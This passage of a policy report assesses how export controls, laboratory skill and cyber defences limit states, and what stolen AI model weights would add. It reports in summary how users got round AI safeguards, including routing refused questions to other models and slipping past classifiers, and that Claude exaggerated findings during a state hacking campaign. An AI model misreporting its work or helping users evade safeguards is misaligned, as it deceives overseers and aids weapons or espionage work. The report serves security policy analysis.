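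Iraq also began to replace foreign suppliers with domestic production. The Iraq Survey Group found that Baghdad saw its dependence on foreign precursors as a weakness, planned three plants of its own from 1985 and started building them between 1986 and 1988. The United Nations overview dates Iraq's domestic precursor projects to after 1988, perhaps because it counts from a later stage of the work. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the projects before Iraq became independent of foreign suppliers.

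In August 1990 the CIA expected Iraq to make nearly all the precursors it needed by 1993, eight years after its first plans to do so, according to *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, a declassified paper published by The Black Vault. The Gulf War prevented anyone from testing this forecast, but there is reason to think it was too confident. The CIA believed that Iraq was producing 2,000 tonnes of agents a year by the end of its war with Iran, whereas Iraq later declared about 3,850 tonnes for the whole period from 1981 to 1991. Inspectors could not fully verify Iraq's figure, but if it was roughly right, the CIA had overrated Iraq's industry, and self-sufficiency might have taken longer than eight years. In the meantime, Iraq was still importing what it could not make.

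Iraq's chemical weapons program ended under much heavier pressure than export licensing. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and inspectors worked inside the country after the war. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it resumed production. The group also did not find that Iraq's smuggling network had bought precursors in bulk.

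Iraq's network could still deliver large forbidden goods under the embargo. UNMOVIC discovered that Iraq had imported at least 380 missile engines between 1999 and 2002. The Iraq Survey Group attributed Iraq's restraint to its wish to see the sanctions lifted and its fear of attack if anyone discovered banned weapons. Sanctions and inspections had changed what the government was willing to risk, which an export licence system alone does not do.

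### Syria

Syria also built its chemical weapons program with foreign goods, although the public record of its purchases is much thinner. William Hague, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament in July 2014 that British companies had exported hundreds of tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 1983 and 1986, and that Syria had probably used them in its program. Most of these sales came before tight controls, but later sales went through the licensing system. The German government disclosed in 2013 that it had approved the sale of more than 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, and said it had no sign that any of them went into weapons.

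Licensing authorities also stopped at least one set of sales. Britain licensed two chemical exports to Syria in January 2012. It revoked the licences that July, after the EU tightened its sanctions and before the goods had left. It is not clear whether Syria found the same chemicals elsewhere, or how long such refusals delayed the program.

In August 2013 an attack with chemical weapons near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors. Ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals out of the country by June 2014. A government with a modest chemical industry had built up a large stockpile while the Australia Group was coordinating export controls, and it gave the stockpile up because of a military threat.

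Syria had surrendered its declared stockpile, so it would have needed new supplies to make more chemical weapons. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*, the French government said Syria had been trying since 2014 to obtain a common industrial chemical that its weapons program could use. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) reports that the EU had added this chemical to its list of banned exports to Syria in July 2013. Three Belgian companies nevertheless shipped it there without a licence from May 2014.

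The companies made 24 shipments by December 2016, some of which contained other chemicals. According to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports to Syria*, the total was 168 tonnes to Syria and Lebanon together, while Bellingcat (2018), an investigative website, put Syria's share at 96 tonnes. The companies said they had acted in good faith, had not known about the rule change and had sold to private makers of paint and varnish. The supplier said it had traded with private partners in Syria for 20 years.

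A court in Antwerp convicted all three companies and two managers in February 2019. According to *Belgium* (2019), a note on the verdict by the law firm Duane Morris, the fines came to about €921,000, of which the companies had to pay only €200,000. One manager received a suspended four-month sentence and the other a 12-month sentence.

The charges concerned missing licences, so the conviction does not establish that the chemical went into weapons, and the buyers may have been making paint. But the case shows that unlicensed trade in a controlled chemical could continue from an Australia Group country for more than two and a half years while Europe was supposed to be watching Syria. The shipments began ten months after the EU acted. Three campaign groups have also asked about another route. According to TRIAL International's *German and Belgian authorities react to new findings on chemicals'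 exports to Syria* (2019), chemicals made in Germany and Belgium reportedly went through Switzerland in 2014 to a company with links to the Syrian government.

### How far the controls slow a government

Defenders of export controls can draw a good argument from the same records. UNMOVIC, which had access to Iraq's files and staff, concluded that licensing "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's purchases before 1991. Every extra broker, bank account and shipment also raised the price. By 1985 Iraq depended on one trader for an essential chemical. If customs officers had stopped him, part of the program might have stalled for years while Iraq finished its own plants.

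Both governments had also bought heavily before the rules existed. A state starting today without plants or stocks would face export controls from its first order. Iran offers some support for this. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*, the CIA reported in September 2000 that Iran's chemical weapons program still relied on foreign technology, equipment and precursors, 15 years after the Australia Group first met. But the CIA also thought that Iran was "rapidly approaching self-sufficiency".

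The effect of export controls on quality is less certain. Iraq's chemical weapons were often impure and did not keep well. This hardly mattered during the war, when Iraq used chemical agents as fast as it could make them, but it became a problem when Iraq wanted a lasting stockpile as a deterrent. Worse ingredients or equipment may have contributed, but the inspectors described the poor quality as a technical barrier that Iraq had failed to overcome and did not attribute it to export controls.

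Foreign purchases also leave records outside the buyer's control. Inspectors used suppliers' data to find dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Packaging found in Iraq led them to a supplier of materials for growing bacteria, whose sales records helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons program. This is probably the most lasting benefit of the controls, since a government that makes everything at home leaves no such records abroad. But records help to prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time and can act on them, and inspectors made this discovery after Iraq had lost a war and let them in, years after it had produced the weapons.

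Higher cost is the weakest of these arguments when the buyer is a government. Iraq had oil revenue and was fighting what it saw as a war for survival, so it paid the higher prices. A small terrorist group facing the same prices might have had to give up, because it would have had no ministry to place the orders and no intelligence service to carry the cash.

The states most capable of stealing well-guarded model weights generally have large chemical industries, so they can buy most precursors and equipment without an export licence. Cyber powers with weaker industries, such as North Korea under sanctions, are an exception. The cases suggest that controls delay these states by months to a few years for particular goods, and that they would need perhaps most of a decade to do without foreign suppliers. They will still have the stolen weights when the goods arrive, so the delay is useful only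 if other governments notice the program and respond in that time.

UNMOVIC did not think licensing was enough to be reasonably sure that dual-use goods stayed out of weapons. It wanted effective controls in every supplier country, international notification of sales to Iraq and inspectors who could check the goods on site. Iraq accepted inspectors after a military defeat, and Syria did so under threat of attack. A major power that steals a model is unlikely to have been defeated or to face such a threat.

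### Fissile material

States seeking nuclear weapons face a much tighter chokepoint because they need fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A British government dossier published in September 2002 reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research institute, had suggested that year that Iraq could assemble a nuclear weapon within months if it obtained fissile material abroad. The dossier was badly wrong about Iraq's existing chemical weapons, but this estimate concerned what Iraq lacked, which on the institute's account was mainly fissile material. There is no open market for it, civilian industry has little use for material of that grade, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks stocks in most countries. Making it requires enrichment plants, or reactors and facilities to separate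 plutonium, which are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded after long efforts that other governments had noticed. A state with a stolen model and no fissile material would still face most of that work, whereas a state with a chemical industry can already make or buy most precursors at home. The fissile material chokepoint does not constrain the established nuclear powers, which have their own stocks.

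## Laboratories, staff and practical skill

A weapons program that has its materials still needs access to a laboratory, which means premises with working equipment, legal cover to use them undisturbed, and staff with tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing). A government can provide the premises and legal cover by deciding to. Skilled staff are harder to find, and some governments spent decades and large sums without getting the weapons they wanted.

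### Premises and legal cover

A private group working on a dangerous organism has to equip and run a workspace without neighbours, landlords or the police noticing. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which reviews a book on past biological weapons programs, Philip Egert notes that a terrorist group would need clean, continuous power for several years without being detected. He considers the work physically impossible otherwise. Government laboratories already have power, buildings, guards and an official reason to exist.

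International law does little to remove this cover. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and it defines a banned weapon largely by purpose. Members may not hold organisms or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Jacques Hymans of the University of Southern California, another of the reviewers, complains that whether something counts as a weapon therefore depends on whether the owner's lawyers can find some other excuse for it. A government can usually say, often truthfully, that it is developing vaccines or defences.

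A state can even hide the purpose of the research from its own scientists. Biopreparat, an organisation central to later Soviet weapons work, employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real aim only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

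Governments are still adding laboratory space. In October 2024 The Washington Post published satellite images of new buildings at Sergiev Posad, a military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists had studied viruses as weapons. Some of the buildings had features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous organisms. Russia describes the work there as defensive, which the images can neither confirm nor disprove. But they show that a government under heavy sanctions could expand such a site within a few years without outside permission.

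### What past programs achieved

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argued that skill and organisation limit weapons programs more than materials do, first in a 2012 article and then in a longer 2014 book, both titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. The following figures from her book come from different decades and are only roughly comparable.

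| Program | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Several traditional agents in working weapons; engineered ones never got past exploratory research |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, with no missiles to carry the agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years alone | Ineffective bombs |
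| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Laboratory skill is hard to transfer. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a young Belgian researcher who spent a year in New York learning a standard way of preparing cells. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. Biologists also judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and many cannot explain how they know. Some of this skill belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and experience with one organism helps little with another.

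When the Soviet Union founded Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from an older facility. American scientists had started without such teachers, and veterans of their program told Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about their organisms to use them as weapons. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

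The Soviet Union hindered its own program by hiding it. Because it had signed the 1972 convention, it had to conceal the work from other governments, so it spread facilities across the country and limited what scientists knew about one another's projects. Eden and colleagues recount that rivalry between services, political interference and fear of arrest also hindered the work, and that some staff falsified their results. Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy hinders covert programs generally, because it stops knowledge from reaching the people who need it. Managers who fear a leak also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones, as when South Africa put a dentist in charge of a weapons facility.

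A government can therefore shield a program almost completely at home but much less well abroad, and it can lose some of the skill it has paid for by concealing the program from foreigners.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and premises but none of a state's protection. Its biological team had little relevant training, and lost some of the practical skill it had built up when the sect moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. The sect carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it never produced a working biological weapon. The Soviet bioweapons program had many of the same organisational faults, but it could survive decades of mistakes, draw on a strong scientific tradition and work without worrying about the police.

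Hymans thinks the record is less comforting than Ouagrham-Gormley's book suggests, because the book never defines success. A general wants a weapon that hits a chosen target, works predictably and spares his own troops, but someone who only wants mass death needs none of this. Hymans points to the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. By the book's account, large-scale Soviet tests of the anthrax weapon came only in the late 1980s, so the program nearly caused a catastrophe years before it had what the army wanted.

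Alexander Montgomery of Reed College, who also reviewed the book, doubts that the Soviet failure with engineered organisms proves much about the science. The program had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything. A better-managed state might have got further with the same knowledge. The histories still suggest that a lack of skill can delay a rich government by five to twenty years, longer than most delays that export controls caused Iraq.

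### What a stolen model could add

If a state program lacks expertise, a stolen model offers it, and the state already has everything the chokepoints restrict. A terrorist group with the same model would still have to find materials and premises and avoid arrest.

An actor's chance of success is A × S, where A is the chance that it gets the materials, premises and freedom it needs, and S is the chance that its people can then do the work. Suppose a model raises S by 20 percentage points. The chance of success rises by two points for a group whose A is 10%, and by almost 20 for a state whose A is close to 100%. These numbers are invented, and a real program has many more steps. But civilian chokepoints limit the benefit of a stolen model only by keeping A low, which they do not do for most states with a biotechnology industry.

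Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical of claims that AI will make biological weapons easy to produce. In the interview she argues that a tool is threatening only when its users have the expertise, the team and the organisation to turn its output into a product. Libya bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges on the black market, but they were later found still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. Her argument is reassuring about a small group with a chatbot, but much less so about governments, which are the most likely to have the team and the organisation.

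A stolen copy would also suit a secret program better than a company-hosted model, because the program could run the copy on its own closed network. A scientist forbidden to consult colleagues in another building could ask the model about their field instead. Nobody has shown that this would work in a weapons laboratory, but poor communication between specialists helped hold back the Soviet program.

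The nearest public example involves conventional weapons. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen with three missile and rocket programs used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another researching and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic says the users in its four cases of weapons development and design already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and used the model for software.

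Anthropic closed the Yemeni group's accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude. Language models are best at writing software, though, and the rocket still seems to have failed. Laboratory biology depends far more on manual skill than writing software does.

### Trials with novices

The best test of whether a model can replace laboratory skill took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so in this respect they were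 closer to stolen copies than to public products.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled how researchers build a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but no instructions beyond each task's goal and safety training. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

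This design resembles the situation of a state with laboratories but no specialists. Participants did not have to find premises, order materials or hide from anyone, so A was 100% and only S remained to be measured. The main result was that the models of mid-2025 did not raise S.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, however. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the tasks proved much harder than that. At the success rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results lean towards a modest benefit:

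- 68.8% of the AI group learned to grow cells, against 55.3% of the others. Chance could explain this gap, though among people who attended nearly all the sessions it was wider and statistically significant.
- The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.
- A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean it did harm, to 2.62.

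Participants had the most trouble with the models when assembling DNA. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not easily notice these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

Hong and colleagues think trained scientists might benefit more, since they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. If so, the trial understates how much a stolen model would help a state with competent biologists. A secret program that promotes people for loyalty would lose some of that advantage, because its staff would be more like the novices.

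Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that models can put into words much of what such a project requires. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

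Their test does not fully support that conclusion, because they assessed what the models wrote, not whether anyone could follow it at a laboratory bench. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most participants who used newer models failed. But the trial gives Brent and McKelvey some support. More than half the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. The models' worst errors concerned sequences and materials, which are matters of written knowledge, so later models may well make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already do.

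If Brent and McKelvey are right, attackers' lack of skill protects us less, whether the attackers are private or state-backed. DNA screening would then become more important against private attackers, but not against a government that can make its own DNA.

### The missing trials with experts

A state would employ trained biologists, but nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much a model helps them in the laboratory. The available tests measure experts' written answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat, giving some of them GPT-4 and others only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version without the usual refusals. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

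Anthropic found a clearer effect with a stronger model in 2026. Biologists with doctorates who used it scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. Both companies were testing their own products, and a good written plan can still fail because of problems that appear only in the laboratory. The results still fit Hong's suggestion that people who know more get more out of a model.

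### Scientists already using Claude

More direct evidence about state laboratories comes from people who used Claude in regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic describes five biological cases but withholds the countries, the institutions and most technical details. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and counted roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

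In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the operator was back within days. He then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

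Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Judging by the data, the research group probably had samples of the virus. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest, and the company judged the help "primarily clerical". In a third case, a customer of an account reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a full grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The draft took about an hour and covered the central hypothesis, experiments, statistics and fallback plans. The classifiers let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

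Outsiders cannot check these reports, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. None of the five cases proves that a model helped to make a weapon. But several of these scientists had institutional backing, and some had access to secure laboratories and dangerous organisms. They also disguised who they were to use a frontier model. The only barriers that visibly held them back were Anthropic's classifiers and account checks, which a thief with the weights would not face.

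Theft would also add less for a laboratory that can already get answers from the platform's more permissive fallback model, because the laboratory would gain only the stolen model's advantage over the fallback. In the summer of 2026, that advantage might have been large for difficult experimental design and small for editing a report.

### States that already have the experts

The governments most capable of stealing well-guarded weights generally also have strong universities, drug companies and defence laboratories. Their S may already be high, which leaves little room for a model to raise it. If S is 90%, even a perfect adviser could add only ten percentage points. The host of Hear This Idea makes the general point that a tool matters little if it mainly helps people who could already make the weapon. Leading states also may not want such weapons. Egert notes that the United States worked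 on them for almost three decades without producing one that met its military needs.

A government whose scientists already know the work gains little from a stolen model, whether or not DNA companies screen their orders. This is a good reason to expect less harm from a theft by a leading state, and a developer can allow for it when estimating uplift. But if the developer then lowers its security further because DNA screening and export controls exist, it is relying on barriers that did nothing to keep the uplift small.

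Leading states may also have less of the relevant expertise than one would expect from their universities. The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, the Soviet program closed in the early 1990s, and practical skills fade without use. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks former weapons scientists could recover their skills faster than newcomers could learn them, but many will have retired or died. A new program would have to begin mostly with civilian biologists, much as Vector did.

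It is unclear whether a model could shorten Vector's five years. Models learn mainly from written material, which contains little of what the older facility's trainers showed Vector's staff in person. Ouagrham-Gormley also recalls former weapons scientists saying that their biggest problems began when they started making the product, and a model cannot run a production plant. She would worry more about a technology that made living organisms behave predictably.

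A model may help more with design, where the Soviet program made the least progress and AI has already produced working virus genomes. It could also save time for experts who need no instruction, as the one-hour grant application suggests. For a leading state, the most likely gain from stolen weights is faster research and perhaps new designs. Its own laboratories could start testing those designs without waiting for a supplier or a licence.

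## Barriers to cyberattack

A cyberattack needs no organisms, precursors or laboratory, and a model that writes software can do much of the work itself. The main obstacles are police work and the target's own defences. A criminal with a capable model may still have his servers or money seized, or go to prison. He may be unable to afford undisclosed software flaws that would let him into well-maintained systems, and defenders may already have fixed the flaws he knows about.

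### Servers, money and arrest

Intruders use their own servers and registered internet domains to send commands to the machines they have broken into. Police with a court order can seize the servers or domains if the hosting company or registrar is in a cooperating country. In February 2024, police from ten countries took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs. The gang was online again within a week, but many of the criminals who had rented its software left.

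Government hackers also lose infrastructure to seizures. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind two platforms that a Chinese contractor had built to scan networks and hide the source of traffic. The clients of the contractor's employer included China's Ministry of State Security and its army, and its targets included NASA and the US Senate. The seizure came eight years after the group started work, and it left the people and their clients in China untouched.

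A government can keep its most important machines at home, where foreign police have no power. It still needs some machines abroad, because an attack from a ministry's own address would identify the ministry. But an intelligence service that loses a rented server can rent another out of its budget, and AI speeds up the replacement. Anthropic found that GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian state espionage, used Claude to register domains and set up the servers behind them.

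Payment is a weak point for anyone who attacks for profit. A gang has to collect its ransom, usually in cryptocurrency, and turn it into money it can spend, while investigators follow the transfers and ask exchanges to freeze them. In 2021 American investigators recovered about 64 of the 75 bitcoin that a fuel pipeline company had paid a gang. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The Russian espionage group took hundreds of gigabytes, and Anthropic mentions no ransom demand. Spies want the information itself and the state pays them, so investigators have no ransom to trace.

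North Korea is the main exception. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025. A government that steals to raise revenue has to launder the proceeds, much as a gang does.

Arrests can end a criminal group's work, but a state does not arrest its hackers for doing what it employs them to do. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law forbid extraditing citizens, so foreign charges mainly limit where the accused can travel. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan because American prosecutors accused him of stealing virus research for China's Ministry of State Security. A few such arrests may deter recruits, but they do not stop an agency from operating.

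Some criminals have part of this protection. Russia has long tolerated gangs that leave Russian targets alone, so they too risk arrest only when they leave the country. Unlike a government service, a gang can lose that tolerance whenever it becomes inconvenient to the state.

### The price of unknown flaws

A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is valuable to attackers because no fix exists for it. They can buy such flaws from brokers or pay skilled people to find them. In 2023 a Russian broker publicly offered up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would take over a phone, and said it sold only to Russian companies and government bodies. Few gangs could pay that much for one tool, but a large intelligence service can, and it also employs full-time researchers to find flaws.

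AI is eroding this barrier, and it probably helps private attackers more than governments, which could always pay to overcome it. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in common website software. The attack worked against at least four sites, and he got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, ran automated searches for flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no government behind it.

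China's government can learn about security flaws without buying or finding them. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulations also generally forbid researchers to publish details before a fix exists, or to give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

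The ministry enforces the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in a program used across much of the internet and told its foreign maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports pass from the ministry to other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, probably as a result of the rule's first year in force. Microsoft inferred this from the timing. The rule also has an ordinary civilian purpose, because defenders need such reports.

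Still, few chokepoints show a state's authority over a gatekeeper so clearly. A company that discovers a flaw in its product must by law give the details to the ministry, though it can refuse to sell them to a criminal. The deadline also falls well before most fixes are ready. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that serious flaws found by Anthropic's models take two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, the ministry would know about a flaw for around 12 days before a fix existed, and for longer before most users had installed it.

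### Patching and network defence

Installing a patch closes a flaw to government hackers as well as criminal gangs. Governments cannot exempt themselves, and they have no authority over the defenders of a foreign network, so they have to find an unpatched machine or another flaw. Other routine defences also work against both groups, including a second step at login, separate networks for important systems and staff who watch for intruders.

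Some evidence suggests that these defences hold back state hackers even when AI is helping them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using Claude against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but the company could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions. Defences were not the only reason, because Claude often exaggerated its findings, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, and Anthropic closed the group's accounts over the ten days after it detected the campaign.

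Basic precautions would also have blocked much of what Anthropic saw in 2026. None of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers got in through stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched devices.

But a determined service can keep looking for a weak point, and AI has made this easier. When security products detected GTG-20006's malicious software, the group's AI agents rewrote the code until the products no longer detected it. Each detection used to give defenders time, because attackers had to build new tools by hand. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body.

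### What stolen weights would add

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, the Mythos class, in the operations it studied. Stealing the weights of those models would therefore give a state a more capable model than the groups behind these operations had. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the difference in capability on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

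AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, which Anthropic had already released to the public. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

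Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at the launch prices in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more computing power, such as a large state running its own copy of the model, could expect to do better.

AISI's networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started each attempt with access to the network. The results therefore show what a model can do after someone has got into a small, weakly defended network.

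Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra address the earlier problem of getting in. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed it as the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

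OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts directed an OpenAI model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it is less likely to have exaggerated a result that obliged it to delay and restrict that product.

OpenAI relies on safeguards to make Astra fit for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the refusals nor OpenAI's classifiers would constrain a thief who had the weights, so a company that relies on these safeguards to make a Critical model safe also needs to protect the weights from theft.

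As in biology, stealing a model gives a state only that model's advantage over the ones it already has. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for part of the work. In July 2026, a suspected Chinese operation used up to eight AI agents to compromise at least 85 accounts on Taiwanese government systems in four days. Nobody has established which model it used. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Chinese security companies claim to have built equivalents of Mythos. Stealing Mythos would add little for China if those claims are true but could add a great deal if they are mainly marketing, and outsiders have no good way of checking.

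A stolen copy would also let a state hide its targets and tools from the model's developer, so victims would have to rely on their own defences to detect an attack. By contrast, once Anthropic had detected GTG-1002, it warned the victims, informed the authorities and adapted its defences.

Anthropic argues that state groups now differ from criminals in intent rather than sophistication. Its cases support this for hacking with rented or hijacked accounts, where both criminals and spies ran campaigns that once needed a team. They don't show that criminals can get the best models. GTG-50020, the criminal who demanded up to $2.5 million, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

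### How theft shortens the defenders' head start

Because patching stops every kind of attacker, developers have tried to get it done before attackers have strong models. Under restricted release, a developer first gives a new model to selected defenders so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. It added roughly 150 more in June. In October it merged the project into a three-tier access program, and it vets members of the least restricted tier together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. OpenAI likewise gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities before giving it to other defenders.

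The head start depends on the order of events:

1. The developer finishes training the model. From then on, there are weights to steal.
2. Selected defenders get access and search their software for flaws.
3. They confirm each flaw and report it to whoever maintains the software, who writes a fix.
4. Users install the fix, which closes the flaw on their machines.
5. Attackers get a comparable model, and the head start is over.

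Unlike other attackers, a state that steals a model's weights does not have to wait until somebody builds or releases a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months.

Suppose defenders get a model in month 0 and attackers, without theft, would have an equal one in month 9. Suppose also that it takes three months after a flaw is found to get the fix onto most machines. Defenders will then close in time only the flaws they find at least three months before the attackers start. If attackers steal the model in month T, defenders have T − 3 months of useful searching time, or zero if T is less than 3.

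| When attackers get the model | Head start | Searching time that leads to fixes before the attackers start |
|---|---|---|
| Month 9, with no theft | 9 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Month 4 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Month 2 | 2 months | None |

With these invented numbers, a theft in month 4 takes away five of the nine months but five-sixths of the useful searching time. A real thief would need some time to set up the model and learn to use it. But weights exist before any defender has access to the model. OpenAI had test results for Astra by early August 2026 and was still preparing to give it to the first outside defenders in September. A thief who stole the weights in between could have started using the model before those defenders did. In August OpenAI stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Responding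 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists better protection and encryption of weights among the new measures.

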